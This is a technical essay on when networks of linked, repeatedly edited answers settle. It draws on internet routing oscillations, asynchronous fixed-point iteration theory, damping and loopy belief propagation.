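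In an example called DISAGREE, each of two operators would rather send traffic through the other than directly. It has two stable outcomes, since either operator can go direct while the other goes through it. If both go direct and then switch at the same moment, each finds the other's direct route gone and switches back. In its simplest form, BAD GADGET has three operators in a circle, each of whom goes direct only if the next one doesn't. An odd number of operators can't all satisfy this rule at once, so the routes change forever. DISAGREE's loop is positive because it has two negative links, and BAD GADGET's is negative because it has three, which is consistent with the first having several stable outcomes and the second oscillating.

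Griffin and colleagues combine these examples to prove that deciding whether a stable state exists is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into routes. Each true-or-false variable becomes a copy of DISAGREE, whose two outcomes stand for true and false. Each condition becomes a copy of BAD GADGET that settles only if the variables satisfy the condition, so the routes have a stable state exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether a set of Doyle's reasons has an acceptable labelling is also NP-complete. Working from the links alone can be even harder. *Period Piece* (2026) proves that some problems about the behaviour a graph of links permits are NEXPTIME-complete, so the time needed to solve them grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the graph.

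Revision may never reach a stable state even when one exists. NAUGHTY GADGET, another of the 2002 examples, has exactly one stable state but can still oscillate forever. In BAD BACKUP, the failure of one link removes the only stable state. An overseer who deletes a sub-question could similarly prevent an answer tree from settling.

Multiple stable states have caused trouble in internet routing. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a customer with a main connection and a backup. If the main connection fails, traffic moves to the backup, as intended. After the repair it stays there, because a network further along prefers routes that come from its own customers. To restore the original state, the customer must cut the backup while it is carrying traffic. A customer with two backups may have to cut both at once, although only one of them is in use. No single operator has enough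 local information to find the cause.

The traffic and toll loop can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it has settled on heavy traffic and a low toll, and a faulty count briefly changes traffic to light. If the toll overseer edits before anyone corrects the count, the toll becomes high. Correcting the count then has no lasting effect, because the traffic overseer sees a high toll and writes "light" again.

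### What a designer can do

A designer can break every feedback loop by freezing one answer in each. Revision then settles, but nobody finds out whether the overseer of a frozen answer would still agree with it. Freezing the wording in the bridge tree hid such a disagreement.

Layering replaces a loop with separate questions for each year, up to a chosen final year. This year's traffic depends on last year's delay, and this year's delay depends on this year's traffic. The dependencies no longer form a circle, so Robert's theorem applies. In the traffic and delay loop, however, the final answer alternates between heavy and light as the designer adds years. In a layered version of the traffic and toll loop, the final answer repeats the first guess. If drivers react a year late, the alternation may be a useful forecast. Otherwise, layering hides the fact that the original question had no stable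 answer, or had two.

A designer can recover this information by trying every possible answer at the cut. Both loops in the bridge tree pass through traffic, which is either heavy or light, so two trials are enough. Suppose again that heavy traffic requires both a low toll and a short delay. If the designer assumes heavy traffic, the delay is long and the toll is low. Given these answers, the traffic overseer writes "light", so the assumption fails. If the designer assumes light traffic, the delay is short and the toll is high, and the overseer writes "light", so the assumption holds. Cutting k nodes with two possible answers each takes 2ᵏ trials, or 1,024 for ten nodes, so the method suits trees where every loop passes through at least one of a few nodes.

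Another option is to give a whole loop to one overseer, who can look for answers that fit together. This works for three short questions about a bridge, but a loop of fifty long questions would no longer be split into the small, separate tasks that were the reason for using a tree.

Designers can also restrict the update rules. Griffin and colleagues prove that routes settle on a single outcome if there is no "dispute wheel", a circle of operators who each rank a route through the next one at least as high as a route of their own that avoids it. The result holds on any fair schedule, and it still holds when links break. Operators can avoid dispute wheels by all preferring routes with lower total weight, using shared link weights that are all positive. Overseers could try to follow a shared standard too, but the proof covers only choices between routes, and a comparable measure for answers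 would be much harder to define.

If restricting the rules is impractical, the system can detect loops as it runs. Griffin and colleagues describe a routing extension in which each route carries a history of the changes that led to it. A repeated entry reveals the conflict and the operators involved. Edits in an answer tree could carry similar histories, and a program could find the repeats without interpreting the questions. Merely slowing down nodes that change often doesn't help, because the oscillation continues in "slow motion", as the same researchers note of routing. Damping, which blends old and new figures, is a different remedy.

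The system could then block further edits to the loop, but that would keep whichever answer is current. It could also pass the conflict up to the root as part of the answer. In the traffic and toll loop, the council would learn that a low toll pays for the bridge only if drivers expect a low toll, and it could announce the toll before the bridge opens.

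## When do answers converge whatever the order of editing?

In the bridge tree, the answers about traffic and delay cycle forever if they are yes or no, but settle if they are numbers. With numbers, a change can shrink as it goes round a loop. For example, an extra 1,000 cars add a minute of delay, and that minute deters only 250 cars. If changes shrink enough everywhere in the tree, revision converges on a single state, whatever order the overseers edit in and however old their copies are. Changes must shrink more to guarantee convergence in any order than when all the answers are edited at once, and if the answers are in words, the distance between them must be measured differently.

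### Contractions

A contraction is an update that reduces the distance between any two states to at most c times its previous value, where c is a fixed number below 1. If c is 0.8, two states that are 10 apart are at most 8 apart after one update and 6.4 apart after two. By Banach's theorem, a contraction on lists of numbers has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any starting state.

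If the first update moves the state by a distance s, the second moves it by at most cs, the third by at most c²s, and so on. These steps add up to at most s/(1 − c), so the state converges to a limit, which the update leaves unchanged. There can't be two fixed points, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place.

This covers synchronous editing, where every overseer works from the same state. In asynchronous editing, an overseer may see a mixture of states, so the way we measure distance matters. For example, if a tree has two answers whose final values are both 0, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each a straight-line distance of 1 from the final state. An overseer who reads the first answer from the first state and the second answer from the second state sees (1, 1), which is 1.41 away and so further from the final state than any state the tree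 has been in.

The maximum norm avoids this problem because it measures the distance between two states by the largest difference at any one node. If every answer and every copy in use is within r of its final value, so is every mixture of them. Suppose the update is also a contraction in this norm, with factor c. Each edit then produces an answer within cr of its final value. Once the overseers have edited every node and stopped using older copies, the whole tree is within cr. After they do this again, it is within c²r.

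Answers come in different units, so each node needs its own scale. A 1982 theorem by El Tarazi, which Magoulès and Gbikpi-Benissan (2018) recount in *Asynchronous parareal time discretization for partial differential equations*, allows this by guaranteeing convergence if the update is a contraction in a weighted maximum norm. This norm divides the difference at each node by a positive weight, then takes the largest result.

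The bridge tree needs such weights. Near the resting state of 8,000 cars, a $2 toll and an 8-minute delay, an error of 1,000 cars shifts the toll by about 25 cents and the delay by one minute. If we count 1,000 cars, $1 and one minute as equally large errors, the traffic rule fails the test, because errors of $1 in the toll and one minute in the delay can together put traffic off by 1,250 cars. We can instead count 1,000 cars, 40 cents and 1.5 minutes each as an error of size 1.

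| Node | Errors of size 1 in what the overseer reads | Largest resulting error | Size of that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 40 cents and 1.5 minutes | 775 cars | 0.78 |
| Toll | 1,000 cars | about 25 cents | about 0.63 |
| Delay | 1,000 cars | 1 minute | 0.67 |

The toll is more sensitive to changes in traffic when traffic is light. At 6,000 cars the toll is $2.67 and its factor rises to 0.83, which is still below 1. So with the cost settled at $16,000, any fair order of editing leads to the same result if traffic starts between 6,000 and 10,000 cars, the toll between $1.20 and $2.80, and the delay between 5 and 11 minutes. No choice of weights could extend this guarantee to every starting state, because the rules have a second fixed point at 1,600 cars.

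Contractions of this kind are uncommon. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson (2023) point out in *Asynchronous Iterations in Optimization* that even gradient descent, a standard method of minimising a function by stepping downhill, is a contraction of this kind only under strong conditions. In an answer tree, an overseer who averages the neighbouring answers fails the unweighted test, because if all of them are 1 too high, the average is also 1 too high.

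### The Chazan–Miranker condition

A rule is linear if each answer is a weighted sum of the answers it depends on, plus a constant. The weights form an influence matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in answer i when answer j rises by 1. For linear rules, synchronous editing converges from every starting state if and only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. This is because the spectral radius is the factor by which each synchronous update multiplies a deviation in the long run.

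Chazan and Miranker found the corresponding test for asynchronous editing in 1969. Every fair schedule converges from every starting state if and only if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1, where |A| is the influence matrix A with all minus signs removed (Chow, Frommer and Szyld, 2020, *Asynchronous Richardson iterations*). The spectral radius of |A| is never smaller than that of A, so this condition is at least as strict as requiring the spectral radius of A to be below 1.

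The two tests can disagree. Take two answers whose final values are 0, with these rules:

x₁ becomes 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂

x₂ becomes −0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂

The influence matrix has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), and its spectral radius is about 0.85. If we plot the state as a point in the plane, each synchronous round turns it by 45 degrees around the final state and brings it 15% closer. The update is therefore a contraction in straight-line distance, so synchronous editing converges. Without the minus sign, every entry is 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2.

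A schedule that exploits the difference needs old answers of both signs. Suppose each node has recently held both 1 and −1, and the overseers make these four edits:

| Edit | Node | First answer, as read | Second answer, as read | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | First | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 3 | Second | −1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Second | 1 | −1 | −1.2 |

Each node has now held both 1.2 and −1.2, so the overseers can repeat the pattern with these larger answers. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and exceeds 6 after ten repetitions. The schedule is fair, since both nodes keep getting edits and no copy stays in use for long. Four synchronous rounds from (1, 1) are enough to produce answers of both signs at both nodes.

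The same rules can diverge even when the overseers always read current answers rather than old copies. This happens if they edit one node until it stops changing before they turn to the other. The first answer approaches 1.5 times the second, and the second approaches −1.5 times the first, so each full cycle multiplies the deviation by 2.25. The answers still converge with up to three edits in a row at each node, but diverge with four or more. A manager who asks for each answer to be finished before work on the next begins could therefore prevent the tree from settling.

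The two tests agree if a tree has no negative loops. As with yes-or-no answers, rewording can then make all the influences within each loop positive, so removing the minus signs doesn't change the spectral radius. The spectral radii differ when loops of opposite sign overlap, because their effects can cancel under synchronous editing but may not under other schedules. In the bridge tree near 8,000 cars, the toll loop and the delay loop cancel exactly, so the spectral radius is 0. Without the minus signs it is 0.71, so this tree passes both tests.

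For linear rules, Chow and colleagues show that if the spectral radius of |A| is below 1, the update is a contraction in some weighted maximum norm. The proof adds a tiny positive number to every entry of |A|. By a standard theorem, the resulting matrix has an eigenvector whose entries are all positive, and these entries serve as the weights.

Failing the test means only that some fair schedule does not converge from some starting state. Chow and colleagues note that delays in asynchronous computations are often milder than the worst case, so these computations may converge anyway.

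### What old answers cost

If the update is a contraction with factor c in a weighted maximum norm, revision still converges when it uses old answers, though more slowly. Suppose that every node gets an edit at least once in any B + 1 consecutive steps, that no copy is more than D steps old, and that each overseer uses the latest version of their own node. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson show that the error after k steps is then at most c^(k/(B+D+1)) times the starting error.

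With ten nodes and c = 0.8, for example, synchronous editing cuts the error to 1% in 21 rounds, or 210 edits. Editing the nodes in turn takes at most 207 edits if the copies are current and at most 413 if they are up to ten steps old.

The answers still converge even if the copies get steadily older, but convergence may be extremely slow. If overseers edit every node at each step but use copies that can date from halfway back to the start, Feyzmahdavian and Johansson's bound takes about 1.6 million steps to fall to 1%.

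Using old copies can still be faster than waiting for fresh ones. Coleman and Sosonkina (2026), in *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure*, ran three kinds of calculation with one worker delayed by a tenth of a second. The runs finished 2.9 to 16.9 times faster when the other workers carried on without waiting, although the total amount of work increased. An answer tree with one slow overseer might also finish faster this way if its rules contract.

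### Overseers who make small errors

People and language models don't follow a rule exactly. Suppose each edit lands within e of what the rule would give. If the largest error in the tree is V, an edit now leaves an error of at most cV + e. Repeating this brings the bound down towards the value of V at which cV + e equals V:

V = e / (1 − c)

With c = 0.8 and e = 0.02, the tree ends up within 0.10 of the fixed point, five times the error of a single edit. With the same overseers, it would end up within 0.40 if c were 0.95, and within 2 if c were 0.99. A tree with c just below 1 may therefore end up too far from the fixed point to be useful.

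If the errors vary from one edit to the next, the answers can keep moving within the bound forever. This matters when another answer depends on a threshold. For example, the corrected bridge tree settles on a toll of about $3.17, and the root answer changes at $3. The root answer won't change if the toll can be off by only 10 cents, but it may keep changing if the toll can be off by 20 cents.

One remedy is to let overseers leave an answer unchanged when the change they would make is smaller than some tolerance e. If they otherwise follow their rules exactly, the same formula applies, because an unchanged answer is within e of what its rule would give. El Baz, Spiteri and colleagues prove that asynchronous iterations modified so that they can stop reach a final state in finite time, within a limited distance of the exact fixed point. The formula can also be used during a run to bound the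 tree's distance from the fixed point. If c is 0.8 and no overseer shown the current state would change an answer by more than 0.02, the tree is within 0.10 of the fixed point.

Contraction also limits the damage from a single large mistake. If somebody writes a wrong figure and the overseers then resume following their rules, the effect shrinks repeatedly by the factor c until it disappears. In the yes-or-no version of the traffic and toll loop, a brief mistake could change the outcome permanently.

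Overseers may also differ. Chow and colleagues allow a different rule at every step, provided that all the rules have the same fixed point and shrink the distance to it, measured in the same weighted norm, by at least a common factor. A cautious overseer and a bold one can therefore edit the same tree if they would pass in the same state. Any disagreement about when to pass counts as part of e.

### Damping

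Damping means moving only part of the way from the current answer to the new one. The averaging in the Albany traffic model is an example. To see what it does, let the gain g of a loop be the factor by which a deviation comes back after one trip round. If each edit moves the answer a fraction a of the way, a deviation x becomes:

(1 − a)x + agx = (1 − a + ag)x

With a gain of −1.5 and no damping, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. If each edit instead moves only a fraction a of the way to the new value, it multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2.5a, which lies between −1 and 1 as long as a is below 0.8. Moving halfway gives a factor of −0.25, so the deviation shrinks quickly, and moving 0.4 of the way removes it in one edit.

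Damping can't stabilise a loop whose gain is above 1. If the gain is g and each edit moves an answer a fraction a of the way to its revised value, each edit multiplies a small deviation by 1 + a(g − 1), which exceeds 1 however small the steps are. Near the second fixed point of the bridge tree, with 1,600 cars and a $10 toll, one pass around the loop makes a small deviation in traffic about six times as large. Overseers who move only 1% of the way still enlarge it by about 5% at each edit. Damping slows the tree's departure from that state, so someone who stops watching early could mistake it for convergence.

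Damping helps less when overseers work from old copies of the loop. In the loop with a gain of −1.5, suppose each overseer knows their own latest answer but calculates a new one from a copy that is one round old. The loop converges only if each edit moves the answer less than 0.67 of the way to the newly calculated one. With copies two rounds old, the limit falls to 0.53.

No amount of damping makes this loop converge on every fair schedule. If the overseers move a fraction a of the way, the influences, ignoring minus signs, add up to (1 − a) + 1.5a, which is always above 1. The two-node example with influences of 0.6 is a damped loop. Its original rules set the first answer to 1.5 times the second and the second to −1.5 times the first, and the overseers move 0.4 of the way. That much damping makes synchronous editing converge, but it doesn't guarantee convergence for every order of editing.

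If a designer can choose the next node at random and knows how old the copies may get, weaker conditions are enough. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson show this for rules that contract only in straight-line distance. Let m be the number of nodes and τ the largest number of other edits that can land between reading the tree and writing an answer. The expected squared error shrinks steadily if each edit moves this fraction of the way:

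1 / (1 + 5(τ/m + √(τ/m)))

With 100 nodes and up to 25 edits in between, overseers can move about 21% of the way. The proof assumes that the age of the copies is independent of which node is edited next. Feyzmahdavian and Johansson warn that this may be false if some parts take longer to update than others, and hard questions probably take longer than easy ones.

In several other results, too, older information calls for weaker reactions. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) proved that a large class of methods resembling gradient descent still converge when many processors share the work, provided that delays and gaps between messages are not too large. *Asynchronous Jacobi and randomized Gauss–Seidel methods in shared and distributed memory* (2026) shows that, for systems of linear equations, the effect of old information stays bounded as delays grow if the coupling between the parts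 shrinks in proportion. If copies in an answer tree became twice as old, the comparable remedy would be to make the answers depend on one another half as much.

When all influences are positive, damping is not needed for convergence but does not prevent it. Chow and colleagues prove that if such a matrix has real eigenvalues and a spectral radius ρ below 1, asynchronous editing converges for any a below 2/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.8 the limit is about 1.11, so overseers can overshoot slightly. Damping does slow convergence: when the rules contract by a factor c = 0.8, moving halfway raises the factor to 0.9, and cutting the error to 1% takes 44 rounds instead of 21.

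Overseers might instead save time by continuing a trend: if the toll has fallen in the last two edits, the next overseer could lower it a little further than the rule suggests. Numerical analysts call this momentum, and it works much better when everyone edits together. In Chow and colleagues' setting with ρ = 0.9, the best synchronous method adds about 39% of the previous change to each step, but their guarantee for asynchronous editing holds only up to about 5%. *A Distributed Asynchronous Generalized Momentum Algorithm Without Delay Bounds* (2025) shows that, with suitable settings, editing with momentum converges under any delays. Its proof combines two updates into one and shows that the combined update is a contraction in the maximum norm.

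A central coordinator could also extrapolate the whole tree from its recent states. Coleman and Sosonkina tested one such method, Anderson acceleration. It helped in two calculations where each result drew on the whole state. It failed at every setting they tried in another calculation, where each part read only its immediate neighbours and late results overwrote pieces of the extrapolated state. An answer tree is closer to the calculation where the method failed, since each overseer sees only neighbouring answers and replaces only one of them.

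### Answers in words

Most answers in a tree are text, which can't be averaged or multiplied by a number. But the argument for the maximum norm still works if we replace shrinking distances with shrinking sets of possible answers.

A box is a set of states defined by listing the allowed answers at each node and allowing every combination. "The toll is $2 or $3, and traffic is anything" describes a box. "Either both towns build a bridge or neither does" doesn't, because what one town may do depends on the other. Mixing answers from different states in a box always gives another state in the box. This property is needed when revisions use old copies of answers, because those copies may come from different states.

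The nested-box condition requires a series of boxes, each inside the one before. The first box contains the starting state, the rules take every state in a box to a state in the next, and the boxes close in on a single final state. Magoulès and Gbikpi-Benissan credit the general version to Bertsekas in 1983. Üresin and Dubois later adapted it to discrete data, such as text, where the last box contains only the final state. For a numerical contraction, the boxes contain the answers within r, cr, c²r and so on of the final values, scaled by the weights.

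The condition guarantees convergence on any fair schedule. If every answer and every copy in use belongs to the same box, each edit produces an answer in the next box. Daggitt and Griffin prove that the whole tree moves at least one box further in after one pseudocycle, in which each node first stops using old copies and then gets an edit.

In a tree without loops, the boxes follow the levels in Robert's theorem. Take the bridge tree after the cost correction, with the wording of its questions frozen:

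| Box | Cost | Delay | Traffic | Toll | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | any | any | any |
| 1 | $22,400 | 8 minutes | any | any | any |
| 2 | $22,400 | 8 minutes | 8,000 cars | any | any |
| 3 | $22,400 | 8 minutes | 8,000 cars | $2.80 | any |
| 4 | $22,400 | 8 minutes | 8,000 cars | $2.80 | build |

Each level that settles takes the tree one box further in, and the same boxes would work if every answer were a paragraph.

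Gurney found a way to describe these boxes as distances. An ultrametric is a distance that is zero only between identical states and is the same in both directions. For any three states x, y and z, the distance from x to z must also be at most the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. This means two short steps can't add up to a longer one, as they can with ordinary distances. For example, the distance between two strings of letters can be based on the first place where they differ, with an earlier difference giving a greater distance.

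The levels of a tree give an ultrametric in the same way. The distance between two states of the frozen bridge tree depends on the lowest level where they differ. It is 4 if that level is cost and delay, 3 if it is traffic, 2 if it is the toll, and 1 if they differ only at the root. When two states agree up to some level, the rules give them the same answers one level higher, so each synchronous round brings them at least one unit closer. The states within distance 3 of the final state form box 1, those within distance 2 form box 2, and so on.

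Gurney's theorem covers any rules, with or without loops. Revision reaches the same final state from every starting state, on every fair schedule, exactly when the distance between states can be measured by an ultrametric that meets four conditions. The ultrametric must take only finitely many values, and the states within any given distance of the fixed point must form a box. An update must never move two states further apart, and in a synchronous run the distance between successive states must strictly decrease until the run stops.

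Each condition implies the other. The sets of states within each ultrametric distance of the fixed point serve as the nested boxes. Conversely, numbering the boxes outwards from the final state gives an ultrametric, in which the distance between two different states is the number of the smallest box that contains both. Daggitt and Griffin add that the box condition is known to be necessary only when the number of possible states is finite. That case includes trees with pages of limited length, provided that each overseer always gives the same answer to the same page.

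Gurney's theorem describes a suitable distance but gives no general method for finding one. Similarity of wording is a poor guide, since "build" and "do not build" are nearly the same text but lead to opposite decisions. A single failure to converge to a unique result is enough to prove that no suitable distance exists. For example, the traffic and toll loop has two fixed points when its answers are yes or no, so no ultrametric can work for it.

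Gurney's own example with loops comes from internet routing. Each operator keeps its best routes to a destination, and every route ranks above any longer route built from it. The distance between two states depends on the best-ranked route that appears in one but not the other. When two states disagree about a route, an update can pass that disagreement only to longer routes built from it, which rank lower, so the distance always falls. It still falls when operators keep several equally good routes.

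An answer tree could imitate this for claims that overseers pass along. Each claim would carry the full list of nodes it has passed through since someone read it in an original document. Overseers would reject claims that had already passed through their own node and prefer those with the shortest lists. Gurney's argument would then apply, even if the links formed loops. Two overseers could no longer sustain a claim by quoting each other, but overseers would still prefer a false claim from a nearby document to a true one from a distant document.

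Loop-free trees with numerical answers can benefit from both kinds of shrinking. Magoulès and Gbikpi-Benissan study a method that splits a simulation into successive periods and computes them all at once, starting from rough guesses. The result becomes exact after as many rounds as there are periods, because correct values spread forward one period at a time. If the update is also a contraction, the result can be accurate much sooner. An answer tree with 100 levels might need 100 synchronous rounds to become exact, but with c = 0.5 its error would fall below 1% of its starting size after seven.

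### Trees that keep changing

So far, the nodes and rules have stayed the same, but overseers add and delete sub-questions as they work. Daggitt and Griffin divide time into epochs, periods in which the set of nodes and their rules stay fixed. They call a changing system convergent if, in every epoch that lasts long enough, it reaches a fixed point and stays there until the epoch ends. Each epoch can have its own fixed point, so the tree's answer may change when someone adds a question.

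Daggitt and Griffin's condition requires a series of nested boxes for each epoch. The first box must contain every state that the tree might start the epoch in, because answers carry over from the previous epoch. Every box must also allow the blank answer of a node that isn't taking part. The rules need to make progress only once overseers have stopped using messages from deleted nodes. They checked all their proofs by computer and also provide an equivalent of Gurney's distances for changing systems.

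A loop-free tree with four levels may need four pseudocycles to settle. If somebody adds a sub-question during each of them, no epoch lasts long enough, and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. This requirement is stricter than necessary for many trees. A new question about the cost of the bridge ends the epoch for the whole tree, but it can't affect the traffic answer if traffic doesn't depend on cost.

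When numerical answers contract, a tree under constant change never settles completely, but its error stays limited. Suppose each new question moves the fixed point by at most 1, the overseers complete five rounds before the next change, and c is always 0.8. Five rounds cut the error to about 33% of its previous size. In the long run, the tree ends each epoch within about 0.49 of the current fixed point.

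### Measuring an overseer's influence

To apply these results, a designer needs to know how strongly each answer reacts to the others. The simplest way to measure this is to show an overseer the same page twice, with one neighbouring answer changed. If the neighbour's figure rises by 0.1 and the overseer's answer rises by 0.06, the influence is about 0.6. Repeating this for every link fills in the influence matrix. From this matrix alone, a program can calculate the spectral radius after removing the minus signs from the entries, find suitable weights and estimate c.

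The number of edits grows with the number of links. In a tree of 500 nodes whose overseers each see five other answers, each node requires one edit with the page unchanged and five with it changed, for a total of 3,000. Random variation in the overseers' answers means that many more are needed. Suppose an overseer's answers to the same page have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the designer changes a neighbour by 0.1. A single comparison then measures the influence with a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to distinguish 0.8 from 1.1. Averaging 32 answers to each version of the page reduces the standard error to 0.05 but raises the total to 96,000 edits.

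The results also hold only near the state in which the designer measured them. In the bridge tree, 1,000 extra cars lower the toll by about 25 cents if traffic is near 8,000 cars. Near 1,600 cars, the rate is $6.25 per 1,000 cars. To guarantee convergence, the designer needs to know the strongest reaction anywhere in the box, which a few experiments can easily miss. Thresholds are harder still, because an answer that flips at a $3 toll can react to an arbitrarily small change. Low influence isn't always a good sign, since an overseer who ignores every neighbour fully meets the contraction condition.

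When answers are in words, the designer could record how often each answer appears and measure how changing a neighbour shifts those frequencies. This makes the influences numerical again, much as belief propagation does by exchanging probabilities. But the frequencies can settle while the answers keep changing.

For numerical answers, a program could enforce the limit instead of measuring it. It would store every page an overseer has seen and the answer they gave. When the overseer answers a new page, the program would compare that page with each stored one and set a range around the stored answer, extending c times the difference between the two pages in each direction. If the stored answers obey the limit, the ranges all share at least one value, and the program moves the overseer's new answer to the nearest value that lies in all of them. The overseer then behaves like a fixed rule that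 contracts, so editing in any order converges.

The drawback is that early answers restrict later ones. Suppose the traffic overseer has predicted 8,000 cars for a $2 toll, and the next page is identical except that the toll is $2.40. With c = 0.8 and the weights used above, the new prediction must lie between 7,200 and 8,800. If the overseer has learned that a ferry will undercut any toll above $2.20 and writes 5,000, the program raises this to 7,200.

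## Does two-way exchange of evidence converge, and to the right answer?

An update that contracts always converges, but it may converge to the wrong probabilities. When overseers exchange evidence in both directions, an overseer's own evidence can come back through another and look like new support. Belief propagation prevents the simplest kind of double counting by excluding from each message whatever its receiver sent. On a tree, it gives exact probabilities after a finite number of rounds. On a graph with loops, the messages may never converge, may converge to any of several states, or may produce probabilities that are far too confident.

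Suppose two overseers both ask whether a factory will open, and write their answers as log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no, so 0 means 50% and 1 means about 73%. Independent pieces of evidence add up. The first overseer has evidence that adds 1 and the second has none, so both should end at 1.

If each overseer adds the other's current log-odds to their own evidence, they count the same evidence repeatedly. Their log-odds go from 1 and 0 to 1 and 1, then 2 and 1, then 2 and 2. After ten rounds the first overseer is at 6, or 99.8% sure, and the totals keep growing.

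If each overseer gives the other's answer a weight of 0.5, the update is a contraction, so the answers converge in any fair order of editing. But a quarter of the first overseer's evidence comes back on every round trip, so that overseer's answer settles at 1.33 instead of 1, while the second overseer's settles at 0.67. No weight gives both of them the right answer.

Evidence can also be counted twice when it passes between a cause and its effect. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that carries Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, gives the example of an unreliable report that the sidewalk is wet. The report raises the probability of rain, which raises the probability that the sidewalk is wet, and a careless reasoner then raises the probability of rain again. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado warn that people who overlook the dependence between pieces of evidence count them twice and overestimate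 how likely a claim is.

### Messages that leave out what the receiver sent

Judea Pearl proposed belief propagation in the 1980s and compared it to soldiers counting themselves in a line. Each soldier tells the one behind how many soldiers there are from the front up to himself, and tells the one ahead how many there are from the back up to himself. In a line of ten, the fourth soldier hears 3 from the front and 6 from the back, adds 1 for himself, and gets the total of 10. The count passed backwards never includes anyone further back, so nobody is counted twice.

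For answers, let eᵢ(x) be the support that node i's own evidence gives to answer x, and let ψᵢⱼ(x, y) measure how well answer x at node i fits answer y at node j. The message from i to j gives a weight to each possible answer y at node j:

m(i→j)(y) ∝ Σₓ ψᵢⱼ(x, y) · eᵢ(x) · ∏ m(k→i)(x), with k running over all neighbours of i except j

The belief at node i, which is its current probability for each answer, uses every incoming message:

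bᵢ(x) ∝ eᵢ(x) · ∏ m(k→i)(x), with k running over all neighbours of i

The sign ∝ means the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The two products differ only in that the message to j leaves out the message from j.

For yes-or-no answers, the rule has a simpler form, which Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, use for their convergence proof. With evidence and messages as log-odds, it is:

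tanh( m(i→j)/2 ) = t · tanh( (eᵢ + Σ m(k→i))/2 ), again leaving out k = j

Applying tanh to half the log-odds gives the lead, which is the probability of yes minus the probability of no. The strength of the link is t. If two answers would agree 75% of the time with no other evidence or links, t is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the link passes on half of any lead.

The two overseers who ask the same question have a link of strength 1. The first sends the second a message of 1. The second has learned nothing except from the first, and so sends back 0. Both settle at 1 after one round.

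### Why the result is exact on a tree

Cutting any link in a tree splits it into two parts. The message across that link summarises all the evidence on the sender's side and can't include any from the receiver's side. The messages a node combines therefore carry evidence from parts of the tree that don't overlap.

On a tree, messages do not depend on each other in a loop, even though neighbours exchange them in both directions. A message from i to j depends only on messages to i from its other neighbours, and these chains of dependence end at the leaves. Robert's theorem therefore applies, with messages in place of answers. The messages reach the same final state on any fair schedule, whatever their starting values. In synchronous rounds, this takes as many rounds as there are links on the longest path. A tree with four levels needs at most six rounds, because its longest path can have three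 links up to the root and three down to another leaf. If a program sends messages in dependency order, one pass up and one pass down are enough.

Suppose the factory opening affects whether traffic is heavy, which in turn affects whether the bridge pays for itself. Each pair of neighbouring answers agrees 75% of the time, and the only evidence makes it 80% likely that the factory opens. The second column below shows the exact probabilities, which belief propagation reaches in two rounds. The third shows where the answers settle if each overseer sends every neighbour their whole current belief, including what that neighbour told them.

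| Question | Belief propagation | Sending whole beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Will the factory open? | 80% | 86% |
| Will traffic be heavy? | 65% | 73% |
| Will the bridge pay for itself? | 58% | 62% |

Both methods converge. The factory's probability should stay at 80%, because nobody else has any evidence about it.

For the result to be exact, every overseer must also know how strong the links are, keep their own evidence separate from what others sent, and combine the two by the formula. An overseer who reads a neighbour's argument and forms a general impression does none of this reliably.

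### A source that returns by another route

Even when the questions form a tree, the evidence may not. Suppose two sibling questions are about future traffic and new shops, and both overseers rely on the same consultant's growth forecast. If the forecast has its own node, the links form a loop from the forecast to traffic, the root, shops, and back to the forecast. Leaving out the receiver's last message stops evidence from going straight back to where it came from, but evidence about the forecast can still go around the loop and return from the other side.

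Suppose the forecast is 80% likely to be right and no other node has evidence. All four links are equally strong. Here, a link's strength is how often the two answers it joins would agree if nothing else connected them.

| Agreement | Forecast, exact | Forecast, belief propagation | Root, exact | Root, belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 82% | 64% | 65% |
| 95% | 80% | 98% | 79% | 97% |

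The error is small when links are weak, because little of the evidence remains after four steps. With strong links, belief propagation turns moderate evidence into near certainty. If neighbouring answers had to agree exactly, each trip around the loop would add the full evidence again and the log-odds would grow without limit, as they did for the two overseers who added each other's answers.

*Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures* (Tatikonda and Jordan, 2002) explains such results with a computation tree, which unrolls the loops. The tree starts at one node and follows every path that never turns straight back, adding a new copy of a node each time a path reaches it. The belief at a node after n rounds is the exact probability at the top of a computation tree n links deep. A tree that starts at the forecast has more copies of it four links away, eight links away, and so on, along two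 branches. Belief propagation treats these copies as separate sources of identical evidence.

With several loops, the copies multiply. If four questions are all linked to one another, unrolling ten rounds gives a tree of 3,070 nodes.

### When the messages converge

The starting messages sit at the bottom of the computation tree, which gets deeper with every round. Their long-run effect depends on whether influence dies out over long distances. Physicists describe this with Gibbs measures. A Gibbs measure on an infinite tree assigns probabilities to the whole tree so that the probabilities for any finite part, given its surroundings, follow from the local links. The same links may allow one such measure or many.

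Tatikonda and Jordan prove that if the infinite computation tree has only one Gibbs measure, belief propagation converges to the same result from any starting messages. If the messages fail to converge, the tree must have more than one Gibbs measure. Even with several measures, the messages may still converge to one of them.

Checking for a single measure is hard in general, but Tatikonda and Jordan give a sufficient test. For yes-or-no answers, it uses the coupling J, defined so that, with no other evidence, two neighbours are e^(2J) times as likely to agree as to disagree. The link's strength t is then tanh J. If every coupling has size J, the number of neighbours times J must be below 1 to pass the test. For nodes with three neighbours, J must be below 0.33, so neighbouring answers may agree at most about 66% of the time.

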